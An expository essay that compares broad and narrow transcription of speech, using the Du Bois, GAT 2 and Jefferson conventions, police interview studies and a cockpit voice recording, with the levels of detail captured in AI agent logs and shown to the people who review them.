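# Narrow and broad transcription as a model for logging and reviewing AI agents' actions

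## Broad and narrow transcripts, and how they compare with agent logs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's booking system. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the final answer. The software around the model records each run in an agent log. Auditing an agent means reading these logs to find out what the agent did and whether anything went wrong. A reviewer is a person who does this, and an automated reviewer is a language model that does it.

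Logs vary widely in what they record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides their contents into inputs (the task, the available tools, any standing instructions to the model), execution (a loop of model calls and tool calls that may run from a handful of steps to thousands) and outputs. Execution includes the reasoning text the model writes while working out what to do, which often shows signs of intent before the agent acts. The output usually includes a self-report, the agent's closing message about what it did. A sparse log may contain little beyond metadata (the time, type and status of each action), without the content sent or received.

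A log that holds only metadata won't show an auditor that the agent copied the wrong figure out of a document, while a log that holds everything will include the error but may be so long that the reviewer never finds it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts a long run at over a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write; a hundred thousand is about the length of a novel), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) accepts that nobody can read every log in a large collection and recommends sampling, with some logs read in full and others only at the start and end. Reviewers who do this will miss faults in the middle of the logs they read only in part.

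For decades, people who study conversation have faced the same problem of deciding how much of what they hear in a recording to write down. They call a transcript broad if it records only the basics, and narrow if it also includes finer features such as timed silences and changes of pitch.

### The scale from broad to narrow

The terms "broad" and "narrow" come from phonetics. In the nineteenth century the English phonetician Henry Sweet devised Romic, an alphabet for speech sounds, with a Broad version and a Narrow version that marked finer details of pronunciation. Phoneticians still use both terms. A dictionary can print one broad form of the word "little" for British and American readers alike. A narrow transcription distinguishes the quick tap of the tongue that most Americans use in the middle of the word from the catch in the throat common in southern England.

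In *Discourse Transcription*, a handbook from the University of California, Santa Barbara, Du Bois, Cumming and colleagues (1992) apply the terms to whole conversations. They define a broad transcription as one that represents at least the fundamental features of spoken discourse without trying to capture every possible feature and distinction. A narrow transcription tries to capture more of them. For instance, it might mark loud and quiet speech, which a broad one would not. They treat the difference as a continuous scale.

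To illustrate the scale, they rank 21 features in three groups. The top group of nine, which they would put in any transcript, includes the words themselves and the places where two speakers overlap. The bottom group of seven includes breathing, background noise, phonetic detail and "latching", where one speaker starts with no gap after another. Order within a group means little, and they caution that even the grouping is tentative, because laughter and breathing move up or down depending on the researcher's interests.

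Narrow transcripts take a lot of work to produce. The handbook's checklist has 31 steps for a narrow transcript and 19 for a broad one. The broad checklist omits steps such as marking accents and lengthened sounds and timing pauses with a stopwatch. A full narrow transcript can easily take several hours of listening for each minute of talk.

Conversation analysts, who study how speakers take turns and respond to one another, more often call a detailed transcript "Jeffersonian". They call a plainer one "verbatim" or "orthographic". *The Conversation Analytic Approach to Transcription* recounts that Gail Jefferson developed the notation named after her in the 1960s while typing out recorded conversations. *Challenges and Methods in Annotating Natural Speech for Neurolinguistic Research* makes a similar distinction between "clean verbatim", which leaves out fillers, stutters and false starts,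 and "full verbatim", which is more complete.

### Deciding what to write down

Du Bois and colleagues hold that a complete transcript is impossible even in principle, because a listener could attend to a virtually endless number of small phonetic differences. Transcribers therefore choose what to record based on their research question. For example, oral historians edit out false starts because they want the content of an interview, but discourse analysts find them especially revealing. Transcribing a whole conversation at a phonetician's level of detail would hide the overall patterns in a mass of symbols. An earlier handbook with the same title, *Discourse Transcription* (Du Bois, Cumming and Schuetze-Coburn, 1988), had already warned against transcripts that contain more than a reader can absorb.

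The 1992 handbook acknowledges that this is circular, since a researcher would have to attend to a detail before knowing that it is dispensable. Its answer is to rely on experience, one's own or other people's, along with theory and the aims of the research. That works well enough for a linguist with a settled question, but less well for an auditor, because the fault in an agent's run may be of a kind that nobody has seen before.

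A transcriber also cannot apply a level mechanically. A broad transcript normally leaves out coughs, but Du Bois and colleagues would expect even a broad one to include a cough that is somebody's only reply to an invitation. A noise from the next room seldom matters, unless it is breaking glass or the doorbell. A human transcriber notices these cases and makes exceptions, but logging software with a fixed list of fields does not. If the software omits the text that tools return, it does so at every step, even one where a tool returned nothing and the agent went on as though it had an answer.

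One convention in the handbook is directly relevant to logs. Du Bois and colleagues write each intonation unit, a stretch of speech under a single pitch contour, on its own line and end it with a comma, full stop or question mark to show how the pitch finished. They use a double hyphen when the speaker breaks off midway. If they left the line unmarked, a reader could not tell whether the speaker had stopped short or the transcriber had forgotten the symbol.

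Agent logs have the same ambiguity. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out a log format in which a tool call produces one event when it begins and another, with the same identifier, when it finishes. A call with no closing event may have hung or crashed, or the logger may have lost the second entry. An explicit entry for "cancelled" or "timed out" would serve the same purpose as the double hyphen.

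### Transcription and coding

After they finish listening to a recording, analysts add many labels to the transcript, such as marking a turn as a question or a complaint, or tagging every phrase that refers to the same person. Du Bois and colleagues call this coding. Their rule of thumb is that a mark counts as transcription if the analyst has to listen to the tape to make it, and as coding if the written transcript is enough. Measuring a pause requires the tape, but deciding whether "he" in line 40 is the man from line 12 usually does not. They want the two kept separate because several researchers may share one transcript, and each will want a copy without other people's judgements.

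For an agent, the rule is to record at the time whatever nobody could work out later from the log alone. Reviewers can add a label such as "the agent ignored an instruction" afterward, provided the log holds both the instruction and the action. But the log needs to capture the permissions in force when the agent acted, unless another system recorded them.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions behind its actions. When the original log lacks this information, later analysis can only infer it. One system the paper describes, Watson, reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's observable inputs and outputs. Under the handbook's rule, this reconstruction is coding, even though it resembles a record. A reviewer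 could mistake it for the agent's own reasoning text when it is another program's guess.

Even a complete log does not record the outcome of a session, which *Agentic process evidence* distinguishes from what happened during the session. For example, an agent may have sent the right command and received a normal reply while the customer's booking stayed wrong.

### A transcript built for later refinement

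In *A system for transcribing talk-in-interaction*, the linguists Selting, Auer and colleagues (2011) turn the scale into a working procedure called GAT 2, which has three levels.

The minimal transcript records the wording, divided into intonation phrases, along with overlaps, pauses, hesitations, laughter, audible breaths and unintelligible stretches. The basic transcript adds what a reader needs to avoid misunderstanding the words, above all the main accent of each phrase and the pitch movement at its end. For example, "I see this text on my screen" is a plain statement when the accent is on "screen". Accenting "text" suggests "and not that picture", and accenting "I" suggests "and not you". The minimal transcript is the same in all three cases. The fine transcript adds secondary accents, jumps in pitch, and changes in loudness, tempo and voice quality.

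GAT 2 puts breathing in its minimal level, while Du Bois and colleagues rank it sixteenth of 21. Both systems are careful and were designed for much the same kind of research, yet they differ on what is basic. They therefore don't provide a ready-made order of importance for agent logs.

The "onion skin" principle does carry over to agent logs. Under this principle, a transcriber should be able to add detail to a simple transcript without revising what is already there. Selting and colleagues ask for a wide right-hand margin to leave room for additions. They allow researchers to save space by running the phrases of a long monologue together in one block, but caution that this makes the transcript harder to expand later. They also recommend using the minimal transcript to pick the passages that deserve more work. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and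 clinicians*, a study of medical interpreting, followed a similar order. The researchers transcribed their recordings verbatim, identified 93 stretches of storytelling, and refined only those in Jeffersonian detail.

Working this way saves a great deal of labour, but the transcriber looks more closely at a passage only if something in the simple version draws attention to it. The transcriber can therefore miss problems that lie entirely in features the simple version omits.

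### From recording and transcript to capture and reading

The study of talk involves a recording, a transcript of it, and someone's reading of the transcript. An agent audit has three corresponding stages.

| Stage | In the study of talk | In an agent audit | Can a later reader undo the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The audio or video recording | What the software writes to the log during the run | Usually not |
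| Display | The transcript | The view, extract or summary that a reviewer receives | Yes, by going back to the recording or log |
| Review | Reading the transcript | Reading what is on display, in full or in part | Yes, by reading more |

Two settings follow from this. The capture level is how much detail the software logs while the agent runs. The reading level is how much of that detail a reviewer is shown or reads. The two can differ widely for the same run. For example, a reviewer may see only a one-paragraph summary of a very full log.

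TRACE, the research system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), is at the narrow end of capture. It stores the complete context assembled before each model call, the request as sent to the model's provider, every tool definition and tool call, and every change to files in the workspace. A researcher can look up what information the agent had at any step instead of inferring it from the final output.

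*View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2026) shows how to vary how much a reader sees without changing how much is recorded. The program it describes takes one log, which for a coding agent may exceed ten thousand lines, and produces three views. The full view keeps everything, the second reconstructs what the user saw, and the third selects relevant content and attaches line numbers that point back to the full view. The program numbers the lines before it cuts anything, so every pointer matches a line in the full view.

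They tested the views on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents, by giving them to a language model that studies past runs and writes notes for later ones. Pass rates rose by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points, and the model read half to two thirds fewer tokens. This is decent evidence that a reader can do better with less text. However, the experiment measured how well agents performed with the notes, and a reader who writes useful notes may still miss faults that an auditor would want to find.

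The parallel between transcripts and agent logs is loose in one respect that the table does not show. Du Bois and colleagues put words first in their list, so even the broadest transcript includes them, but a log with only metadata has none. Such a log resembles a telephone bill, which gives the exact time and length of every call but nothing anyone said. An agent log can thus be very narrow about timing yet contain no content, so a single scale from broad to narrow does not describe it well.

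The more serious weakness is that an agent log often has no original recording behind it. Du Bois and colleagues compare a transcript to old paper currency backed by gold, where the gold is the original recording. Anyone who doubts the transcript or has a new question can listen to the tape. The tape is incomplete too (an audio recording misses where people were looking), but it always holds more than the transcript. In an agent run, messages and tool results pass through the software, and any that the software does not store are gone when the run ends.

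Other records can partly substitute for an agent log. The files the agent changed remain, and the systems it contacted may have kept records. Wang and colleagues describe tools that observe an agent from outside, at the operating system or at a gateway between the agent and its tools, but these records usually carry less context about what the agent was doing. Rerunning the task does not recover the first run. The same model name may not always refer to the same underlying model, so TRACE logs both the name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports.

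In the handbook, Du Bois and colleagues could tell transcribers to be selective because the tape stayed in the archive. For agents, that advice suits choosing what to show a reader. An omission at capture is usually permanent, so the rule in *Agentic process evidence* is a better guide there. It says the log should be as complete as the surrounding software can make it, although storage and privacy will set limits.

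Nobody appears to have published a comparison of agent logs with broad and narrow transcripts. The nearest work applies fine transcription to people talking with voice agents. *Everything Counts* (2025) and *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) both use Jeffersonian notation for the talk and Lorenza Mondada's notation for gaze and gesture. They transcribe conduct around a conversation and do not extend the method to logs of tool calls. Wang and colleagues divide the handling of agent logs into logging, structuring and mining, which is close to capture, display and review, but their approach comes from software engineering. The comparison is therefore an untested analogy. It is useful if the distinction between capture level and reading level helps to explain why reviewers found or missed a fault. Finding that extra detail made no difference at either level would count against it.

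## A therapy session transcribed twice, and the limits of fine transcription

Gail Jefferson's *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction* (2004) compares plain and detailed transcripts of the same talk. One pair comes from a group therapy session that Harvey Sacks, a founder of conversation analysis, transcribed in 1964 and Jefferson transcribed again in 1985. She calls his version concise and readable, and her own "a nightmare".

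Ken, a patient, is talking about his work. Dan, the therapist, takes up something Ken has said, and Al, another patient, cuts in with a question. Both transcripts come from the same tape, so they differ only in how they display what was recorded.

### "Father" or "bothered"

| Part of the exchange | 1964 transcript | 1985 transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Ken describes a job | I got lost in one job, yeah. | got (·) lost in one jub=↓Yea:h. |
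| Silence before Dan answers | not marked | (0.5) |
| Dan answers | Got lost in it, and your father- | Got lo:st innit ↓e[r, then either (it bo:th[ered) or (y'r fa:th[er) |
| Al asks Ken a question | He know your father? | [Dz 'ee] know yer father? |

A colon lengthens the sound before it, so "lo:st" is a drawn-out "lost". The dot in parentheses is a gap of about a tenth of a second, and (0.5) is half a second of silence. The equals sign means that Ken went straight on to "Yeah" where a listener might expect a break, and the downward arrow marks a drop to low pitch. A left square bracket shows where somebody else starts, and a right bracket shows where the overlap ends. Ken lets out a long breath starting in the middle of Dan's "er", and Al comes in after "fa:th" or "bo:th". Parentheses around words mean the transcriber was unsure of them, and there are two sets here because Jefferson heard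 two possibilities. The odd spellings imitate pronunciation.

In Sacks's version, Dan mentions Ken's father, and Al asks about him. In the later version, Dan may instead have been saying that something had bothered Ken, and Al misheard "bothered" as "father". The bracket marking where Al starts speaking makes this easier to believe, because it comes after only one syllable of the word, and "bothered" and "father" sound much alike.

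Jefferson does not claim that this is what happened. She found "bothered" so improbable that it embarrassed her, and she kept it only because she heard it. On reflection she thinks Al was probably responding to "father", but that doesn't settle what Dan said. In a third account, given in a footnote, Dan said "bothered", Al heard him correctly, and the similar sound reminded Al of Ken's father.

She cites a man trying to sell a plant to show that such mishearings occur. He mentions its buds, the buyer hears "bugs", and they clear up the mistake aloud. In the therapy session nobody mentions a mishearing, so all three accounts remain possible. The detailed transcript gives an analyst a reason to doubt the obvious reading but no way to choose another.

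Jefferson also hears Dan say "er", meaning "or", where Sacks wrote "and", which means Dan is proposing a different account from Ken's rather than accepting Ken's and adding to it. This difference matters more to a reading of the therapy than the length of any vowel, but recording it requires no special notation. Sacks also has "every month there be a raise" where the 1985 transcript has "he raises you". Two people made these transcripts 21 years apart, so we cannot separate the effect of finer notation from that of closer listening by comparing them.

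### Nixon's missing "except"

A White House tape raises the same difficulty. On 21 March 1973 John Dean, the White House counsel, met President Nixon to discuss Watergate. In Stanley Kutler's edition, *Abuse of Power* (1997), Nixon says he doesn't know about anything else. Dean says he doesn't either, laughs, and adds that he would "almost hate to learn some of these things". Kutler explains in his introduction that he cut what he thought trivial or repetitious and usually removed the "uhs" and "ahs".

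In Jefferson's transcript, Nixon goes on, "anything else exchhe[pt". The h's mark breathiness, and the bracket shows Dean starting before Nixon has finished the word. Dean's reply includes "(h)als(h)o". Each h in parentheses marks a small burst of breath, in this case laughter. Kutler's transcript has "almost hate" where Jefferson's has "would also hate".

A reader of the published edition would think Nixon had denied knowing anything more, but "except" suggests that he was about to name something. Jefferson proposes that Dean recognised the word as it formed and cut in to avoid hearing the rest, and that his laugh softened the refusal. She supports this with two other recordings in which a listener responds partway through the crucial word. In one, a woman has said only the first syllable of "accident" when her friend begins a comforting "I know". These recordings show that people can react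 this quickly, but they are not evidence of Dean's motive, and Jefferson offers her account only as a possibility.

She admits in a footnote that she had noticed nothing delicate about this passage until she focused on it for the essay. She had picked it only because her transcript was more detailed than Kutler's at that point. Although she had listened to the tape closely enough to transcribe it, she needed a particular reason to examine the passage before she saw what the overlap might mean.

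### Time

Fine transcripts are slow to make. In Roberts and Robinson's (2004) *Interobserver agreement on first-stage conversation analytic transcription*, four professional transcribers spent up to three hours on two and a half minutes of an everyday telephone call, or up to 72 minutes of work for each minute of talk. Du Bois and colleagues allow more, several hours per minute, for a full narrow transcript. Phoneticians piloting a broad transcript that represented every speech sound still needed 35 to 60 minutes for each minute of speech.

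Few institutions have the staff time to transcribe this finely. Police in England and Wales must record their interviews with suspects, and police staff then type up a record for cases going to court. Haworth, Tompkinson and colleagues (2023), in *"For the Record"*, studied this work in one force with nine transcribers. The 29 interviews they examined ran from 6 to 92 minutes. At 72 minutes of work per minute of talk, the longest would take about 110 hours to transcribe. In practice the transcribers summarise long stretches, with no specific guidance on what to include.

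The usual reply is to save fine transcription for passages that seem to deserve it, as GAT 2 recommends. Jefferson objects that "one cannot know what one will find until one finds it". Mary Bucholtz's *Variation in transcription* (2007) gives an example from John Du Bois, first author on the Santa Barbara handbook. In a 2003 article he quoted single lines of conversation and, to keep them readable, left out the brackets that showed overlap with speakers he was not quoting. After publication he realised that evaluative remarks seem to overlap with other talk especially often, and that omitting the brackets had hidden this.

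Du Bois had published the full transcripts elsewhere, so readers could recover the overlaps, but only someone who already suspected the pattern would think to look. Still, keeping a fuller version available takes much less work than transcribing everything in fine detail.

### Agreement between transcribers

Fine transcription marks are of little use if two trained people would put them in different places. Patterson and colleagues (1996) asked 22 people to transcribe the same segment of talk, and pointed out that conversation analysts had not felt obliged to test whether transcribers agree. Roberts and Robinson went further and measured agreement feature by feature. They split their four transcripts into 1,827 units (words, sounds, silences, breaths and laughs) and coded each on up to 15 dimensions.

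Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of units on which two transcribers agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If each transcriber marks one word in ten as stressed, they would agree by chance on 82 per cent of the words, mostly because both had left them unmarked. Observed agreement on 90 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.44.

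| Agreement | Features |
|---|---|
| "Substantial" (90 per cent accuracy or more) | speaker, order of units, semantics, spelling, cut-offs, bursts of breath |
| "Moderate" (80 to 89 per cent) | pitch, overlap, doubtful hearings, smiling voice |
| Below the acceptable level | pace, lengthened sounds, stress or loudness, intonation |

The features in the bottom row reached an acceptable level of agreement when the researchers counted only whether a mark was present. For instance, the transcribers could agree that a speaker had stretched a sound, but not on how much.

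Narrow phonetic transcription has the same weakness. Researchers generally look for agreement of 80 to 90 per cent between transcribers, but phoneticians have reported agreement as low as 33 per cent for diacritics, the small marks that add fine detail to a phonetic symbol. Agreement drops partly because transcribers with more symbols to choose from will match less often by chance.

The "bothered" reading depends on an overlap and a doubtful hearing, both in the middle band for agreement between transcribers. Transcribers agree more on words, but Sacks and Jefferson still wrote down different ones. A high average over a whole call can hide disagreement at the few places where the sound is unclear, and an analyst's argument may depend on one of those places.

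Transcribers can also agree with one another and still be inaccurate, as the timing of silences shows. Roberts and Robinson found acceptable reliability among transcribers who timed silences by counting rather than with a stopwatch or other device. Clift, Kendrick and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jeffersonian Transcription Conventions* that the transcriber recites "Mississippi one, Mississippi two" at the speed of the preceding talk and allows two tenths of a second for each syllable. They also cite a comparison with instrument measurements, in which Jefferson's timings fell short by about 120 milliseconds, plus roughly 15 per cent for each second, so a second of silence would appear as about three quarters of a second. Earlier research, which *An empirical investigation of pause notation* (2002) extends, found that transcribers who judge by ear miss some pauses altogether.

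Clift and colleagues defend counting by arguing that a gap between two fast talkers means something different from the same gap between two slow ones. That is a fair argument when interpreting a conversation, but it does not help when the exact length of a silence is evidence, as it may be in an accident investigation.

Experienced listeners also notice different things. Bucholtz re-examined a recording of two women, Ava and Bee, who appear to be New Yorkers. The existing transcript spelled some words to imitate their pronunciation, and by her count it showed one dropped r, in Bee's "teeuh" for "tear". She heard Bee drop the sound four times and Ava three. "Tear" carried extra stress, which may explain why the first transcribers noticed that one. She does not insist that her own hearing is correct.

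Copying introduces further errors, and elaborate notation gives a copyist more to get wrong. Bucholtz compared Sarah Michaels's transcript of a child's story with the version Dell Hymes published in his reanalysis. She counted 23 differences, not including his systematic changes. Many were only differences in spacing, but one was a missing "and", a word the girl seems to have used to open new parts of her story. That omission mattered because Hymes was studying the story's structure. Bucholtz suspects the publisher's staff introduced most of the errors.

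### Selection and spelling

Transcribers also differ in what they listen for. Elinor Ochs, who studied children's language, argued in 1979 that transcription is "a selective process reflecting theoretical goals and definitions". Davidson (2009), in *Transcription*, reviewed three decades of writing on the subject and reported that the claim still holds. In one of Ochs's examples, a researcher who transcribes the timing of children's talk learns things about their competence that a plainer transcript would hide, and may revise the theory as a result.

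Like Du Bois and colleagues, Ochs did not want researchers to write everything down. "A more useful transcript is a more selective one," she wrote. But a reader can judge whether the omissions suit the purpose only if the transcriber explains them.

Bucholtz gives an example of a bad omission from her own work. In a 1998 paper on nerdy American teenagers, she quoted a student called Fred in one confident paragraph. Fred was glad to be one of "the nerds and the squares", didn't drink or take drugs, and got good grades. Bucholtz called this "the nerd manifesto". Years later she returned to the tape and transcribed the passage again, in 38 short lines. The new version shows her repeatedly interrupting with questions such as "So that makes you nerds?" It also shows Fred hedging, for instance by pausing for 1.3 seconds after "good grades" and then adding "Mostly."

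She now calls the first transcript "dangerously inaccurate", although she still thinks she was basically right about Fred. Much of what she had removed was words, both Fred's and hers. A plain transcript that kept both speakers would have avoided most of the damage, and she says she should at least have marked the cuts with ellipses. An extract from an agent log should also mark its cuts, because a reviewer who cannot see them may mistake two distant steps for consecutive ones.

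Spelling can also introduce bias. Critics complained that Jefferson's "comic book" spellings, such as "wutche doin'", make speakers look stupid. Linguists such as William Labov held that a person who says "dat" is speaking a dialect correctly, and that a transcript should not present it as a defect. Jefferson's defence is that the same person may pronounce a word in different ways. A Bronx janitor in one of her transcripts pronounces "there" in several ways, and John Dean, as respectable a speaker as she could find, says "to", "tuh" and "dih" in one short passage. He says "to" when the word is stressed and "dih" after a word ending in d. Standard spelling would erase that pattern. This is a good argument for recording pronunciation, but it doesn't resolve the worry about how untrained readers will see the speaker.

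Standard English can also portray people unfairly. Bucholtz cites the anthropologist Michael Moerman's translation of an exchange between a Thai lawyer and a witness. Both use the same Thai word for "many", but in Moerman's English the witness passed "a lot of houses" while the lawyer asks about "many houses", which makes the lawyer sound more educated than in the original Thai. Transcribers can't do much more than let other people check their choices, and Moerman did this by recording the sessions in which he and his Thai assistant worked on the transcripts and making those recordings public.

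### Readers of police interviews

*For the Record* (Deamer, Richardson and colleagues, 2022), a study from Aston University, tested how transcripts affect their readers. It used three minutes of a real police interview with a woman in a British murder enquiry. Thirty people heard the audio, and another thirty read a transcript that marked pauses, stress, overlaps and sniffing, with a key to the symbols.

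The readers judged her more anxious, agitated, defensive and nervous than the listeners did, and less calm and cooperative. They were also more likely to think her account untrue (p = 0.045), but this result is weak because it barely passes the usual threshold and the study made more than twenty comparisons. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of her credibility and the plausibility of her story, or in their verdicts on her guilt.

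Deamer and colleagues suggest that readers fill in what the page lacks. Readers attributed more emotions to her even though they could not hear her voice. Eight of the thirty readers chose the middle of the scale on questions about credibility, plausibility or sincerity and explained that they could not judge well without the audio. The study had no plain transcript, so it could not separate the effect of the transcription marks from the effect of reading in general.

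Tompkinson, Haworth and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual instability in police interview records*, used the same interview with 250 people and varied how the transcript showed pauses. Readers again judged the woman more harshly than listeners did, and this time the difference over whether she was telling the truth was clear (p < 0.001). Judgements also changed with how the transcript showed pauses. Readers who saw marked pauses were much more likely to base their decisions on them than people who heard the same pauses.

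*The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts* (Tompkinson and Haworth, 2024) then compared audio, a plain transcript and a detailed transcript. The detailed transcript marked pauses, emphasis, overlap, whispering and laughter. The researchers used two clips from one mock interview about a fictitious crime, with 150 participants for each clip. Each participant heard or read one version and rated the interviewee on 21 traits.

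| | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 min 26 s | 1 min 59 s |
| Interviewee's pauses over two seconds | none | 2.9, 5.8 and 7.9 s |
| Listeners' mentions of pauses | 7 | 34 |
| Detailed-transcript readers' mentions of pauses | 39 | 37 |
| Effect of adding detail | moved nine ratings away from the listeners' | moved ratings of anger, aggression, agitation and defensiveness towards the listeners' |

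On the first clip, people who read the plain transcript rated the man about the same as listeners did on nine traits, including sincerity, credibility and nervousness. The detailed transcript made him seem less sincere and more nervous. On the second clip, the plain transcript made him seem angrier and more aggressive than the audio did, and the detailed transcript corrected this. But both transcripts made him seem less calm and relaxed than the audio did.

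Participants' mentions of pauses in their written explanations suggest why. Listeners to the first clip hardly noticed its short pauses, but readers noticed them because the transcript marked them with a symbol. In the second clip, the pauses were long enough for everyone to notice. Tompkinson and Haworth propose a "tipping point" past which added marks do more harm than good. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and it rests on two clips of one man. An experiment that varied only the length of the pauses would test it properly.

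If they are right, an accurate mark can still mislead by making a trivial event as prominent as an important one. A log viewer could do the same, for example by giving a harmless half-second retry and a failed payment one line each.

All three experiments measured how far readers' judgements departed from listeners' impressions, which served as the standard. None scored participants on whether they could tell if the interviewee was lying, and a tape can't establish how nervous someone really was. When detail brought readers of the second clip closer to the listeners, it may have made them more accurate about the man or led them to repeat the listeners' mistakes.

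Accuracy is easier to assess when a checker can settle the question by listening to the recording. In the real police transcripts that Haworth and colleagues examined, one line reads "he met someone knew", which could mean someone he knew or someone new. Transcribers used a row of dots for four different things, including silence and overlapping speech, and interviewers interpreted the dots in several ways. In another transcript, a suspect says he would own up if there were enough evidence that he had done it, and the transcriber put the closing words, "yeah I've done it", in a separate box with its own timestamp. A checker with the recording could correct all of these without measuring pauses. Marking silences consistently would take more work, and after their experiments the researchers were no longer confident about how to do it.

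Tompkinson and Haworth therefore return to Haworth's earlier recommendation that anyone who has to assess a police interview should hear the recording. In England and Wales the recording already exists, but the courts rely heavily on the transcript.

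## The Westwind cockpit recording: silences the official transcript left out

On the night of 27 April 1995, a Westwind cargo jet flew into the Ilparpa Range near Alice Springs, in central Australia, killing both pilots and their one passenger. The cockpit voice recorder held the last 30 minutes of sound. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's official accident report, *Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind 1124 VH-AJS, Alice Springs, NT, 27 April 1995* (1996), includes long extracts. Maurice Nevile and Michael Walker retranscribed parts of the tape in Jefferson's notation for *A context for error* (2005). Nevile studies how airline pilots talk to each other, and Walker investigates accidents for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the earlier bureau's successor.

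The crew were practising an approach that descends in steps past three radio beacons. The captain, who was flying, told the copilot that their minimum would be 2,780 feet, the lowest altitude the chart allowed between the second and third beacons. About twenty minutes later he asked the copilot to set "the minima". The copilot set 2,300 feet, the chart's figure for slower aircraft. The figure for a Westwind was 3,100 feet. The captain repeated "twenty-three" and descended, and the jet hit the top of the range at about 2,250 feet.

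### Seven turns in place of one

For each utterance, the official transcript gives a start time, the speaker, the person addressed and the words. The captain's explanation of the steps of the approach, at 19:34:05, is a single entry of nearly 70 words. Nevile and Walker divide the same speech into seven turns with six silences between them. The table shows the middle of the explanation in both versions.

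| Official transcript | Detailed transcript | Silence that follows |
|---|---|---|
| wind in twenty-seven eighty | wind in twentyseven eighty. | 0.3 s |
| that'll be the minimum | °that'll be the minimum°. | 1.8 s |
| we'll see how it looks | see how it looks. | 2.5 s |
| just for a giggle | just for a ↑giggle, | 6.4 s |
| and you can put the steps in now too … | ah::: you c'n put the steps in there too … | 1.5 s |

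The degree signs mark quiet speech, and the arrow marks a rise in pitch. Together the six silences last about 13 seconds. Each comes at a point where the captain could have been finished, so the copilot could have said "okay" or asked a question, but he did neither. In the official transcript the captain seems to talk without a break, so a reader would not expect the copilot to speak until the captain stopped.

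The silences around the altitude matter most, given what happened later. According to the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, the captain mentioned 2,780 feet only once. In the detailed transcript, the copilot doesn't answer when the captain gives the number. The captain adds quietly that it will be the minimum, and 1.8 seconds pass without a reply. Repeating the number would have shown the captain that the copilot had heard it, but the copilot's silence doesn't show whether he heard it or missed it.

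The two transcripts also differ on a word. The captain wants the steps entered "now" in the official transcript and "there" in the other. As with the therapy tape, listening again changed some words as well as adding marks around them.

Some silences are visible in the official transcript. At 19:42:32 the captain asks a question ending "isn't it?", and the next entry starts 32 seconds later. Nevile and Walker time the same silence at 33.8 seconds, longer than the whole interval between the two entries, so at least one timing is slightly off. The original investigators had noticed this part of the tape and reported that the copilot said nothing for over a minute after a dispute about an instrument warning he had failed to mention. Start times were enough to show a silence that long, but not gaps within an entry or short gaps between entries, because the transcript does not record when each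 utterance ended.

### Overlaps, corrections and orders

Nevile and Walker describe four patterns, including silence and overlap. They found more than twenty places where both pilots spoke at once, and in most of them the captain started while the copilot was still talking. This would be normal in everyday conversation, but Nevile's earlier research on airline crews had found that pilots rarely overlap when talking about a task, perhaps two or three times in a flight.

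In one exchange, the copilot reports that he has tuned the second receiver to the Simpson's Gap beacon, and the captain repeats the setting. In the official transcript, this looks like a textbook confirmation. In the detailed version, brackets mark where the captain starts speaking before the copilot has said the receiver's number, so he is confirming a report he has not yet heard in full.

The figure of more than twenty means little without Nevile's figure of two or three for other crews, and the comparison is rough. The accident count covers half an hour that included the descent and approach, when pilots have a lot to say, while the usual figure is for a whole flight. The usual figure also comes from airline crews, and Nevile and Walker assume that a cargo crew should talk in much the same way. They don't say how many flights the usual figure is based on. Even so, the difference is large,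 and workload would have to differ greatly to explain all of it.

Recordings of the same captain on other flights would be a more useful baseline. Colleagues told the original investigators he was a capable and conscientious pilot. Some found his manner firm but acceptable, while others thought him intolerant of junior copilots. He may have talked over all of them on flights that landed safely. The preface to *A context for error* recommends comparing an accident recording with recordings of normal flights, but the paper has no such recording of this captain.

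The third pattern is correction. People usually let a speaker fix his own mistake, or they correct him gently. When the copilot said they would join a "seven mile final", the last straight stretch before the runway, the captain immediately answered "no eleven", with a loud, drawn-out "no". The official transcript includes the words, and a reader could guess from them that the correction was blunt. The detailed version adds the loudness and the absence of any pause in which the copilot might have corrected himself. But one would also want a captain to correct a wrong number quickly, and that may justify the bluntness.

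Nevile and Walker's second example fits less well with their claim that the captain didn't soften his corrections. The copilot worries that another aircraft might take off towards them, and the captain waits 0.7 seconds before saying, "well they can't, we got their freight." The pause, the "well" and the reason are all ways of softening a correction.

The last pattern is how the captain gave out tasks. He used commands, or phrases such as "I want" and "can I have", and often judged the result with "that's fine". The copilot tended to comply in silence or with just "okay". Nevile and Walker think this made the copilot seem to be working for the captain instead of with him. They say the captain used "I" and "you" but almost never "we", yet their own extracts include "we'll go down", "we want that" and "set our steps up", and they give no count of pronouns. They also interpret the captain's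 "thanks" as acknowledging that a duty was done rather than showing appreciation, though they admit in a footnote that less research supports this reading.

### When a missing reply counts as evidence

Pilots are normally silent for much of a flight, so a silence is evidence only when someone was due to speak. Under what conversation analysts call "conditional relevance", a question makes an answer due, and an instruction makes an acceptance or refusal due. If no reply comes, analysts attribute the silence to the person who should have replied. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how firmly a reply was due, which a reader cannot establish from a transcript alone.

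Nevile and Walker call the captain's explanation of the steps an "excellent example" of the copilot failing to respond. However, the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation treats that speech as part of the approach briefing, and Nevile and Walker accept that a briefing may be an exception, because one pilot can talk at length during one. They add that the listener still usually gives some acknowledgement. Six silences in a row therefore look odd, but less odd than if they had followed six separate instructions.

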